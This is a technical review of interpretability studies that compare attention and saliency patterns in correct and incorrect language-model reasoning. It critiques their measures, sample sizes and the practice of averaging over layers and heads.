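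In *Focus on Your Question!* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues studied questions that a model answers correctly when it replies at once but gets wrong when it reasons first. They call this toxic chain-of-thought. Across five commonsense datasets, such questions made up 37 percent of the step-by-step errors of Llama-2 13B and 33 percent of those of a second model. (One table attributes the second set of figures to GPT-3.5, and another gives the same figures for Baichuan2-13B.)

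"Toxic" probably overstates the harm done by step-by-step reasoning. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, Llama-2 13B got 57 percent right without reasoning, not far above chance. If its direct answers were unrelated to its reasoned ones, it would still have gotten 57 percent of the questions it missed with reasoning right without it. The actual share was 43 percent. Many of these correct direct answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case reasoning did no harm.

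From 1,000 questions each from Winogrande and CommonsenseQA, Li and colleagues collected 90 and 89 toxic cases and sorted them by hand. In 71 and 48 of them, the problem was inconsistency, which takes two forms:

- **Rationale drift:** the trace is factually correct but doesn't follow from the question. Asked what kind of status the bald eagle has, the model wrote that the eagle is a symbol of America and chose "america" over "protection".
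- **Answer drift:** the trace is sound but the answer departs from it. Asked what people use metal to make, the model wrote "tools and machines" and then chose "metal fabrication shop" over "instruments".

Li and colleagues suspected that information from the question fails to reach the trace in the first case and the answer in the second. To test this for rationale drift, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write new traces for the same questions, and discarded the bad ones by hand. They then compared the flow from question to trace with that in the original traces. Their score resembles saliency but averages the gradient over 20 steps as the attention weights grow from near zero to full size, which makes the linear estimate less crude. They divided the total by the number of sentences in the trace, which partly controls for length.

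In both Llama-2 13B and Baichuan2-13B, the drifting traces received less information from the question, and the gap was largest around layer 15. Li and colleagues call this a shallow layer, although each model has 40 layers. They show the gaps only in charts and report no significance test. The percentages they give for a later repair experiment are possible only with 31 rationale drifts and 23 answer drifts on Winogrande, and 30 and 13 on CommonsenseQA, so each average is probably based on only a few dozen runs.

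The hint itself could have raised the flow. To check this, Li and colleagues also gave hints on questions where the model had already reasoned correctly. The flow changed less there than in the drifting cases, so the hint alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. But part of the gap might still arise because the corrected traces are improbable. The appendix suggests that they removed the hint before computing the scores. Without it, the model would assign a corrected trace a lower probability than the trace it wrote unaided, and improbable tokens produce larger gradients. This effect would be much smaller on questions that the model already gets right, so the check wouldn't rule it out.

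Raw attention avoids the problem because it has no gradient. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison using attention weights divided by the number of tokens in the trace. Most heads still attended more to the question in the correct trace, and the gap was again largest near layer 15. This makes the rationale drift result the most convincing of the early findings, despite the missing numbers.

The test for answer drift added random noise to the attention output at different parts of the text and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer fell. In the first layer, noise on the question and its options lowered this probability much more when the answer was right than when it had drifted. Noise in the feed-forward blocks produced no consistent difference. Information flow from the question to the last token before the answer was also lower when the answer drifted. However, the right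 and wrong answers came from different questions, so question difficulty could explain these differences.

Their repair method, RIDERS, favours tokens that attend more to the question while the model writes its trace, and then places the question after the trace when the model answers. The share of toxic errors in Llama-2 13B fell from 37.1 to 13.5 percent. That fall is weak support for the explanation, because a model that ignored its trace and answered directly would have no toxic errors at all. The rise in accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent is better evidence. (The abstract's figure of 5.5 points matches the gain over answering without reasoning.)

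### Right answers from faulty traces

Low flow through the trace doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) checked by hand 50 traces and answers from Llama 3.1 8B on each of six datasets. On the logic puzzles, 7 of 21 right answers in ProofWriter and 17 of 44 in ProntoQA followed a faulty trace. On the other four datasets, which cover mathematics and common sense, only 3 of 143 did.

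The opposite mismatch, in which a sound trace leads to a wrong answer, happened in only 1 of 182 sound traces. In the older Llama-2 13B it happened in 13 of 109, so it may be largely a weakness of earlier models.

To learn how a faulty trace could end in a right answer, the researchers examined 200 samples from the two logic datasets. They first measured how much the question reduced the model's uncertainty about the words of the trace. The reduction was smaller for faulty traces with right answers than for sound traces, and the faulty traces often left out a fact that the puzzle required. The researchers then measured influence on the answer by following gradients back to the input tokens, which gives one score for the whole network rather than one per layer. Faulty traces influenced the answer less than sound ones. But the facts they left out, which were still in the question, ranked among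 the strongest influences more often than chance would predict, so the model had apparently taken them straight from the question when it answered.

On logic puzzles, false positives like these could hide much of the difference between sound and faulty reasoning. As in the group's earlier study, the gaps appear in charts without significance tests, and the sound and faulty traces don't come from the same questions.

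*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* also compares whole tasks. In 200 traces from three datasets, the trace's influence on the answer rose from beginning to end on GSM8K, where step-by-step prompting helps a lot. It stayed flat on ECQA, a commonsense dataset where such prompting helps little. This difference relates to when reasoning is useful and doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a task.

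### Where the studies agree

The newer *METER* reports its layer-averaged scores, which give some idea of how much correct and incorrect answers can differ. It tested Qwen3-4B on 500 questions, and the model chose an option without writing out its reasoning, so the results are only a rough guide to step-by-step reasoning. The flow from the question to the chosen option was 10 to 14 percent lower in wrong answers across three types of causal question. For questions that ask what caused an event, the flow from the relevant evidence was 26 percent lower in wrong answers (0.125 against 0.169), and the flow from irrelevant text was 34 percent higher. But the flow from the chosen option to the final position was 5 to 8 percent higher in wrong answers for all three types.

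| Study | Model and data | Sample | Pattern in the failures | Length adjustment | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen-14B; GSM8K | 50 right, 50 wrong | Less from question and instruction | Mean per token pair only | Not reported |
| Fan and colleagues | Not named | 50 right, 50 wrong | More from soft prompt, late in the trace | Mean per token pair only | Not reported |
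| Yan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B; GSM8K | 180 wrong, 40 inspected closely | Strong influence from isolated example tokens | None reported | No |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2 13B, Baichuan2-13B; Winogrande, CommonsenseQA | Probably a few dozen per dataset | Less from question | Divided by sentences or tokens | Yes for traces, no for answers |
| *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* | Llama 3.1 8B; ProofWriter, ProntoQA | 200 | Faulty traces take less from question and pass less to answer | Mean over answer tokens only | No |
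| *METER* | Qwen3-4B; causal questions | 500 | Less from question, more from chosen option | Mean per token pair only | Not reported |

The studies that measured flow from the question all found that less information reaches the trace or the answer when reasoning fails. Several also found that failures draw more on a soft prompt, a stray number in a worked example or an irrelevant sentence. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ so much, but most of the studies have the same weakness, which is that their right and wrong answers come from different questions.

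Correct answers don't consistently show more or less flow from the prompt than incorrect ones. Yuan and colleagues found more flow in correct answers, while Fan and colleagues found more in incorrect ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Yuan and colleagues measured flow from a written instruction after the question, averaged over all layers and the whole trace. Fan and colleagues measured flow from a soft prompt (trained vectors placed before the question) in the last layer and the later half of the trace. "Shallow" also refers to different layers in different studies. Fan and colleagues found the strongest flow from the soft prompt between layers 2 and 10, whereas Li and colleagues found the largest gap in question flow near layer 15.

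## Do the scores differ in models trained to reason at length?

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, including false starts and corrections, so they have many chances to lose track of the question or their own earlier results. Three 2026 studies compared right and wrong runs of these models, and all found differences in attention or saliency. Right runs drew more on the question and the early part of the trace, and their final answers drew on the trace roughly in order. Wrong runs drew more on recent text, or on the whole trace without much order. Two of the studies seem to disagree about the role of the question, but their results mostly agree for the same part of the output.

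### Shallow Lock-in and Deep Decay

Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces from identical prompts, which few of the earlier studies did. The length and difficulty of the question therefore can't explain the differences they found. They used the row-normalised saliency and step-to-step averages described earlier, and treated the lowest quarter of a model's layers as shallow and the highest quarter as deep.

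In shallow layers, a thinking step in a correct trace drew on the question and several earlier steps. In incorrect traces, most of the saliency stayed within the current step and the steps next to it, and very little went to the question or the first steps. Xu and colleagues call this pattern Shallow Lock-in.

In the second pattern, Deep Decay, the thinking segment lost saliency in the deep layers for both correct and incorrect traces, but faster for the incorrect ones. The final summary of an incorrect trace drew mostly on itself and the last few steps, while the summary of a correct trace still drew on several earlier steps.

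Deep Decay doesn't necessarily cause an error in a short problem. The last step of the baker's solution, "8 × 4 = 32", already contains the answer, so a summary that ignored everything before it would still be right. The pattern should matter more when the answer must combine results from distant parts of a long trace.

To follow the two patterns across layers, Xu and colleagues plotted thinking self-intensity and summary self-intensity for GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B and QwQ-32B. These scores measure how much a thinking step or the summary depends on itself. In all three models, wrong traces had higher thinking self-intensity than correct ones in the shallow layers, and it fell faster with depth. Their summary self-intensity rose in earlier layers and reached higher values.

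It's hard to judge how strong this evidence is. Xu and colleagues write that the patterns "reliably separate" wrong traces from right ones, but they don't say how many traces or questions they compared. They give confidence intervals for their accuracy results but not for these curves, and they don't report how much the individual traces overlap.

Another problem is that the self-intensities depend on step length. Each token's normalised saliency adds up to 1, so if a step of $n$ tokens drew only on itself, its total saliency would be $n$ and the average over its $n^2$ token pairs would be $1/n$. The highest possible self-intensity is therefore 0.1 for a ten-token step but 0.025 for a 40-token step. A wrong trace full of short steps such as "Wait, that's not right" would have a high thinking self-intensity even if those steps drew on earlier text as much as longer steps do.

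Shorter steps could even produce the faster decline. Suppose the self-intensity of right traces falls from 0.04 in shallow layers to 0.02 in deep ones, and the steps in wrong traces are half as long but otherwise behave the same. The self-intensity of wrong traces would then start higher and drop twice as far, from 0.08 to 0.04. A short summary would also raise summary self-intensity, but it wouldn't make the rise begin in an earlier layer. Xu and colleagues don't report step lengths, so it's unclear whether this happened.

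Low thinking self-intensity in deep layers is also ambiguous because a step that depends less on itself must depend more on something else, which could be the question or a useful earlier result. The map of what the summary draws on is better evidence for Deep Decay, and the weak link to the question is better evidence for Shallow Lock-in. That link doesn't depend on the length of the step that receives the information, and the question has the same length in both traces. The link can still weaken as a trace grows longer, as a later section explains.

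### How the final answer draws on the trace

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, used raw attention instead of saliency to study the link between trace and answer. They examined middle-to-late layers in three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K. Their measure describes the order in which the answer draws on the trace, not how much.

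For each token $i$ of the answer, they take its attention to the $T$ tokens of the trace and rescale it to sum to 1. If $p_{ij}$ is the share that goes to trace token $j$, then

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{j}{T}\, p_{ij}$$

is the attention centroid, the average position in the trace to which that answer token attends. A centroid near 0 lies at the start of the trace and one near 1 at the end. Chen and colleagues then compute the correlation between the centroids and the positions of the answer tokens. It is high when later parts of the answer attend to later parts of the trace.

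Suppose the model solves the baker problem in three steps, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 of the trace, and then writes a short answer that mentions 48 rolls, 8 bags and 32 dollars. For simplicity, the example treats these three numbers as the whole answer.

| Answer token | Attention to step at 0.2 | Step at 0.5 | Step at 0.9 | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
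| 32 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.79 |

The correlation here is above 0.99. However, centroids of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would give a correlation of 1 even though the focus hardly moves. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second score, equal to 1 minus the typical distance (the root mean square) between each centroid and its token's relative position in the answer. This score is 0.86 for the table and 0.69 for the nearly motionless centroids. Both scores work only when the answer goes over the solution again, because an answer consisting of a single number has no order to measure.

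In correct answers, the centroid usually moved forward through the trace, while attention returned to a few important places, such as the conditions of the problem, the plan and the conclusion. The researchers averaged the attention maps of 100 correct GSM8K answers from each of the three models and found a diagonal band in every average. They call this orderly pattern benign self-reading. In the wrong answers they show, attention was scattered and the centroid stayed in roughly the same region.

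Three people rated answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to find out how common the pattern is. An answer counted as orderly or disorderly only if all three agreed.

| Sample | Right, orderly | Right, disorderly | Wrong, orderly | Wrong, disorderly | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random answers | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| 50 right and 50 wrong | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 | 0 |

With the disputed cases excluded, the pattern appeared in 93 percent of the right answers in the random sample and 12 percent of the wrong ones. In the balanced sample, the figures were 96 and 8 percent. No other comparison described so far separates right from wrong answers as clearly.

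The split may be too clean. Chen and colleagues recruited graduate students for the manual annotations but don't say whether they knew which answers were right. The four categories combine correctness with the pattern ("correct with benign self-reading", for example), so the raters may well have known whether an answer was correct when they judged its pattern. Raters who expect right answers to look orderly will tend to see order in a blurry attention map. They agreed unanimously on 297 of 300 judgments, which is remarkable for a visual impression and could mean either that the pattern is obvious or that they were partly judging correctness.

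The centroid correlation could help answer this question because a program computes it without knowing the correct answer. But Chen and colleagues don't report its average for right and wrong answers. They use it, along with other scores, to select examples for a method that steers the model towards orderly reading. Some of those other scores don't allow a neutral comparison, because they rise with attention to correct steps and fall with attention to mistaken ones, as labelled by models such as GPT-5. Wrong traces contain more mistakes, so they would score worse even if the model drew on both kinds of trace in the same way.

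The disorder in wrong answers also needs explaining, because the mistake usually happens earlier, in the trace. Chen and colleagues found few cases in which a correct trace led to a wrong answer, so most of the wrong answers must have followed a trace that already contained a mistake. But an answer can follow from a mistaken trace in an orderly way. The baker's wrong run, "60 ÷ 6 = 10 bags. 10 × 4 = 40", is short and easy to follow, so one would expect its answer to look orderly.

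Chen and colleagues interpret disorder as a sign that the model is uncertain. A simpler possibility is that wrong answers tend to follow messy traces. If the model works out the same quantity five times in a trace, an answer token that depends on the quantity may attend to all five places, which puts the centroid somewhere in the middle. Their results on MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, partly support this. The diagonal band was less regular there, even when averaged over 40 right answers, and they attribute this to longer traces in which the model often goes back over its work.

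One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Grady has 20 red and 15 blue cubes and gives Gage two fifths of the red ones and a third of the blue ones. The question is how many cubes Gage has in total "if Gage had 10 red numbered cubes and 12 blue numbered cubes," which could mean before or after the gift. The model switched repeatedly between 22 and 35 and settled on 35, the expected answer, but then gave 22 as its final answer. The attention map was diffuse, as one might expect from an uncertain model. But 22 appears far more often than 35 in the trace, so an answer based evenly on the whole trace would also have been drawn mostly from the wrong number.

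These results only partly fit Deep Decay. If a summary draws only on the last few steps, as Xu and colleagues describe, its centroid should stay near the end of the trace. If its attention spreads over the whole trace, as Chen and colleagues describe, the centroid should stay near the middle. The centroid fails to move forward in both cases, but its average position in wrong answers would help to distinguish them. The centroid also excludes attention from the answer to itself, which is a large part of Deep Decay.

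### Restating the question

Many reasoning models begin their trace by repeating the problem, with words such as "Okay, let me see. The problem is asking for..." In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) call this an echo of the prompt. They found it in 71 to 86 percent of the GSM8K traces of three open models, and suspected that it helps a model attend to the details of the problem.

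Hao and colleagues tested this mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with one trace for each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The model restated the question in 985 traces, and 63.8 percent of those reached the right answer, compared with 57.2 percent of the others. They note that the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

Hao and colleagues then measured how much attention the whole output, including the trace, gave to its opening. In layers 7 to 18 of the model's 32, this averaged 14.5 percent in right runs and 11.6 percent in wrong ones. In one trace about ducks and eggs, attention to the restatement focused on the numbers and key nouns rather than on function words. They conclude that right runs rely on the restatement as an anchor.

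However, the gap is just as large in runs without a restatement. These are the averages for the last layer:

| | Right | Wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question restated | 13.7% | 10.5% | 3.3 points |
| Question not restated | 13.3% | 9.9% | 3.4 points |

Restating the question raised attention to the opening by only about half a point. Correct runs attend more to the opening of their output, but this doesn't seem to require the opening to repeat the question.

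A check with fixed windows suggests the same. Averaged over all layers, the first 32 tokens of the output received 10.6 percent of the attention in right runs and 8.4 percent in wrong runs. The figures were 16.8 and 13.9 percent for the first 64 tokens, and 20.5 and 19.4 percent for the first 128. That leaves 3.7 percent for tokens 65 to 128 in right runs and 5.5 percent in wrong ones, so the gap reversed. The detected restatements averaged about 219 tokens, so tokens 65 to 128 were often still part of them. If the restatement as a whole were the anchor, right runs should have attended more to that part too.

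Hao and colleagues also deleted the restatement and measured how much less probable the rest of the trace became. This tests dependence more directly than attention does, and it gave the opposite result. The average token became about 3.1 times less probable in correct traces and 3.6 times less probable in incorrect ones. They suggest that a restatement may sometimes make the model more confident in a flawed line of reasoning. However, the deletion makes the trace begin abruptly, which could account for much of the drop in both groups. They report no error bars for this measure.

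Their best evidence that returning to the question helps comes from a different experiment. They cut the traces of failed runs in half and let the model continue, either directly or after the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". The phrase raised the share of right answers from 15.9 to 26.2 percent in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.3 to 29.3 percent in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no reasoning training, the share stayed at 10.6 percent. They didn't try a neutral phrase, so part of the gain may come from interrupting a bad line of thought.

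The attention gap also appears in a base model. In layers 7 to 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, attention to the opening was 1.9 percentage points higher in correct runs than in wrong ones. The gap grew to 2.4 points after training on worked solutions, and to 3.2 points when those solutions began by restating the question.

Some of the 500 wrong runs may not be failures of reasoning. The model got 62 percent of GSM8K right here, while Chen and colleagues report 85.8 percent for the same model on the same benchmark. At 85.8 percent, only about 187 of the 1,319 answers would have been wrong. Different prompts or settings could explain the difference, as could a limit on output length or a grading program that missed correct answers in an unexpected format. If some correct answers were counted as wrong, the true attention gap may be larger than the reported one.

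### Do wrong runs neglect the question or dwell on it?

Xu and colleagues found that wrong traces attend too little to the question, but Hao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared attention in right and wrong runs at each of the first 32 output tokens. Wrong runs attended significantly more to the question at 22 of these tokens, and right runs attended significantly more to the opening of the output at ten of them. Hao and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning shifts attention from the original question to the model's own restatement of it.

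Over the whole output, though, their correct runs attended more to the question as well. In layers 7 to 18, correct runs averaged 12.2 percent and incorrect runs 11.5 percent. The gap was in the same direction in every group of layers. The table gives it as an AUROC and as Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the two groups of runs.

| Layers | Question: AUROC | Question: $d$ | Opening: AUROC | Opening: $d$ |
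|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 7–18 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 19–31 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Hao and colleagues treat attention to the question as a negative control, meaning a measure that shouldn't differ much between the groups. It differs less than attention to the opening, but with 819 right and 500 wrong runs, the gap in the lowest layers is about eight standard errors wide. Even the gap in the highest layers is about three. (The table also gives little reason to single out the middle layers for attention to the opening, since the gap is practically the same at every depth.)

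Layers 0 to 6 are roughly the lowest quarter of this model, where Xu and colleagues observed Shallow Lock-in. So when the two studies cover similar layers and most or all of the trace, both find that wrong runs draw less on the question, even though one uses saliency and the other raw attention. Most of the earlier studies of prompted models found a difference in the same direction. The conflict comes from the first 32 tokens, and the choice of layers or measure isn't needed to explain it.

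The reversal in that window may arise partly because a token's attention weights sum to 1. At the start of the output, there is little to attend to except the prompt and the few words the model has just written, so more attention to those words almost has to mean less to the question. Later tokens can also attend to the rest of the trace. In layers 7 to 18, right runs gave 26.6 percent of their attention to the question and the opening together, and wrong runs gave 23.1 percent. In the wrong runs, the other 3.5 points probably went mostly to later text in the trace. That would fit Shallow Lock-in, but it would also happen if the wrong traces were longer.

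Differences between the questions probably explain more. Hao and colleagues had one trace per question, so their correct and incorrect runs come from different questions. Two runs on the same question have identical weights until their outputs diverge, so any gap at the very start must come from the questions. This is largely true of the next few tokens too, because many traces open with the same stock phrases.

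Question length could explain the reversal. The shares in the fixed-window check grow with the size of the window, which shows that Hao and colleagues add up attention over a segment instead of averaging it per token. A longer question would then tend to receive a larger share, and longer word problems are often harder. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem because their right and wrong traces share a prompt. Comparing the first 32 tokens of right and wrong runs on the same question would show whether any of the reversal remains.

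## What does averaging over layers and heads hide?

A layer-averaged score is a fair summary when right and wrong answers differ in the same direction, and by a similar amount, at every depth. For example, Hao and colleagues found a gap between the two in attention to the opening of the output. Relative to the spread between runs, the gap was about equally large at every depth, so averaging it over all the layers wouldn't be misleading.

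The average misleads when effects at different depths cancel, or when hundreds of other heads dilute the signal from a few informative ones. Shallow Lock-in and Deep Decay, for example, each concern only a quarter of a model's layers. The earlier two-layer example showed cancellation with invented numbers, and a study of uncorrected false claims suggests it happens in a real model.

### Opposite effects at different depths

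When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its 2008 launch, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the same request mentioned a literature review and asked for formal prose in LaTeX, the model described the 2008 launch as fact. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 false claims like this on eight models. Depending on the model, it accepted between 19 and 90 percent of the claims it had corrected when they were presented alone, in at least one of up to ten such task framings.

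To look for a cause, they took 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they appeared within a task. In the eight layers that can attend to the whole text, they measured attention from the last token of the prompt to the claim, averaged over heads. They then computed a score by dividing the share of attention per claim token by the share each token would get if attention were spread evenly. In layers 3 to 11, the score when the model accepted the claim was about 0.6 times the score when it corrected the claim. In layers 19 to 27, it was 2 to 2.3 times as high.

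Chen and colleagues don't report an average over layers, but their ratios allow a rough estimate. The table assumes that the corrected cases scored 1 in every layer, and that the failed cases also scored 1 in layers 15 and 31, for which the text gives no ratio.

| Layers | Corrected | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 11 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 (assumed) |
| 19, 23, 27 | 1.0 | 2.15 (middle of the range) |
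| 31 | 1.0 | 1.0 (assumed) |
| Average of the eight | 1.0 | 1.28 |

The layer average would show 28 percent more attention to the claim in the failed cases. A researcher who saw only that number would conclude that the model attended closely to the false claim and accepted it anyway. They would miss the early deficit, which Chen and colleagues consider the important part because it occurs while the model is settling on its response. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, so that halving and doubling count as equal and opposite, gives a ratio of only 1.10. If the early layers gave the claim about three times as much attention as the late ones to begin with, the plain average would show no difference.

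Whether the average shows an increase or a decrease depends on how the score adjusts for prompt length. The failed prompts are longer because they contain the task instructions (40 words instead of 15 in the Tesla example). The score divides attention by the share each token would get if attention were spread evenly, which is the same as multiplying by prompt length. If the failed prompts were twice as long, the attention weight per claim token would be about 0.3 times as high in the early layers and 1.0 to 1.15 times as high in the late ones, and the average would be 0.64 instead of 1.28. The early layers show a decrease either way, but the late increase may appear only when the score adjusts for length.

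The study also can't show that the early deficit is associated with failure, since the task instructions might draw attention away from any claim, whether or not the model corrects it. Comparing the failures with claims that the model still corrected within the same task would help to settle this, but the attention analysis doesn't include the corrected claims.

The contrast between early and late layers was useful, though. For each token, Chen and colleagues subtracted its attention in early layers from its attention in late ones, and took the largest stretch of high values to be the claim. This stretch overlapped with the real claim by 82 percent on average. Strengthening the stretch's representation in the last layer led the model to correct 33 percent of the claims it had accepted. In a smaller test, this method corrected 35 percent, compared with 10 percent when they picked the stretch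 at random. A layer average would have hidden this contrast because it adds early and late attention together.

### A few informative heads among hundreds

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads. Ten of them have a flow score that is 0.20 higher in correct runs than in incorrect ones, and the other 990 have no difference. The average over all heads then differs by 10 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.002.

Averaging also reduces noise, but not enough to compensate for the small gap. The following result assumes that each head's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.20, independently of the other heads.

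| Score | Gap | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informative head | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Average of the ten informative heads | 0.20 | 0.063 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| Average of all 1,000 heads | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The ten heads together separate right from wrong runs almost perfectly, while the full average does little better than guessing. With 50 right and 50 wrong runs, the sample size in two of the early studies, a standard significance test would detect the gap in the full average only about a third of the time. Real heads probably share some noise, because a long trace can lower attention to the question in many heads at once. Averaging can't remove shared noise, so dilution would be worse than in the table.

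Real models seem to concentrate some decisions in a few heads. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, and ranked the model's 1,600 heads by their effect on each kind of choice. Replacing the output of the top eight heads with their average output removed 62 percent of the model's preference for the first letter of the code it wrote. Doing the same to eight random heads had almost no effect, and doing it to the bottom eight strengthened the preference by 36 percent. An average over all heads would therefore mix a few heads that favour the choice with a few that oppose it and many that hardly affect it. The results include both right and wrong choices, so they don't show that the same heads would distinguish between them.

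In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to short factual questions. They measured how much attention each answer token in Llama 3.1 8B gave to the token just before it, then picked the head in a given layer where this weight was highest on average. That head gave clearly less attention to the preceding token in wrong answers, but averaging over all the heads in the layer "largely obscures this signal". They compared only very good answers with very bad ones, which makes the gap look larger than it would in ordinary use. But this selection applied to both the single head and the average, and only the single head showed a clear difference.

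Averaging over the tokens of an answer can also hide differences. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how widely Qwen2.5-7B spread its attention as it answered science, mathematics and logic questions. The average spread often did not separate right answers from wrong ones. But the spread fluctuated more from token to token in wrong answers, and this difference was significant in layers 3 and 22 on all three sets of questions. They averaged over heads and reported only three layers, so the fluctuation may be stronger in individual heads or other layers.

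### Tracing an error with a single head

A researcher tracing the source of one particular mistake has even more reason to look at single heads. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched for heads that connect the final answer to the reasoning trace in three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, small models trained on the output of the large reasoning model R1. For each head, they added up the attention from answer tokens to the trace, averaged this total over 100 solutions to competition mathematics problems, and selected the ten heads with the highest averages.

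Most of these heads were in the middle layers (8 to 16 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model). Their attention moved forward through the trace as the model wrote its answer, and often stopped near words such as "wait", where the model had begun to check its work. Zhang and colleagues call them reasoning-focus heads. A few heads in the earliest layers also had high totals, but only because the trace is long and they spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier text.

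In the case study, the smallest model had to simplify $4(3r^3 + 5r - 6) - 6(2r^3 - r^2 + 4r)$ to the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The correct answer is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model wrote "C is 0" in its trace and left out the −24. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the model attended to as it wrote those words. Averaged over all heads, most of the attention went to nearby text, which did little to explain the error. But head 2 in layer 16 attended strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored, giving it about five times as much weight as the average head did. They conclude that the model confused the cubic term, which had cancelled out, with the constant.

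The single head reveals a link that the average hides, but that link may not be the source of the error. Before the model wrote "C is 0", it had already combined the terms into $0r^3 + 6r^2 - 4r$, without the −24. Matching that expression to $Ar^2 + Br + C$ gives $C = 0$, so the nearby text in the head-averaged view may be enough to explain the statement. The model made the error one step earlier, when it left out the constant, and the case study doesn't examine attention at that point. Zhang and colleagues also note that the selected heads attended to the correct −24 when the model wrote "C is 0", but the model still didn't use it properly.

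### Why average at all?

Testing every head separately makes it easy to mistake chance for a real difference. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. With 50 right and 50 wrong runs, if the heads were independent and unrelated to correctness, the best one would still typically show a gap of almost 0.7 standard deviations and an AUROC of nearly 0.7. Averaging over all layers and heads gives a single comparison, so no one can pick the best-looking layer or head after seeing the results.

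*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows how much the choice of how to summarise heads matters. The study measured how far the heads in one layer shifted their attention towards a passage, and compared them with 72 heads in three other layers. Comparing the layer's strongest head with the median of the others gave a ratio of 4.5. Comparing the two medians gave 1.9, and comparing the two strongest heads gave only 1.16. When the researchers shuffled the heads among the layers, a randomly chosen layer still had a strongest-to-median ratio of 3.46, so most of the apparent 4.5-fold effect came from picking the largest head. They reported the comparison of medians.

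Averaging also works better when an effect is spread over most heads, because it removes more noise than selecting any subset of them. But a researcher can't know in advance whether the effect is widespread, concentrated or reversed at some depth.

### Between one average and a thousand heads

Depth bands are the simplest compromise. Three bands of layers would give three comparisons instead of one, enough to reveal the reversal that Chen and colleagues found. Researchers need to fix the bands in advance because moving a boundary by a few layers can strengthen or weaken a result. Earlier work can guide where to put the boundaries. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), for instance, the most informative layers were on average about 30 to 60 percent of the way through the model.

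Researchers can also select a few heads by a rule that ignores whether answers are right. Zhang and colleagues ranked heads by how much attention they pay to the trace, and eight of their top ten heads reappeared when they switched from mathematics to ordinary user requests. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few sentences of the trace. It scored every head in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on two halves of its problems, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.67. This shows that the heads behave fairly consistently, though the study used only 20 traces from ten problems. Either rule can miss heads that are informative for some other reason.

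The alternative is to select heads by their results and test them on new data. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this for a text-copying task, using part of the data to choose five of 144 heads. On the rest, disabling those heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (a logarithmic unit), compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Disabling them also affected an arithmetic task, and the difference between the two effects was within the range for random heads. The test therefore confirmed that the heads mattered for copying, but didn't show that they were specific to it.

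A full layer profile shows the most, and *VAttnPO* (2026) is a good example of how to report one. The paper describes a training method for models that answer questions about images. It scores how far a model's attention to the image departs from a reference pattern, obtained by giving the model the correct answer, and compares the scores of right and wrong answers to the same question. It reports the gap at seven depths in each of three models, with 95 percent intervals that treat all answers to one question as a unit.

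Wrong answers departed further from the reference than correct ones at every depth in all three models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the intervals for all seven layers excluded zero. The gap was largest in layer 20, but the researchers report that they couldn't distinguish it from the gap in layer 16. They don't correct for having examined seven layers. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, would leave about six of the seven results significant in Qwen3-VL-8B and none in the other two models. Because the gaps all have the same sign, a layer average would have been a fair summary here, but knowing that requires the results for each layer.

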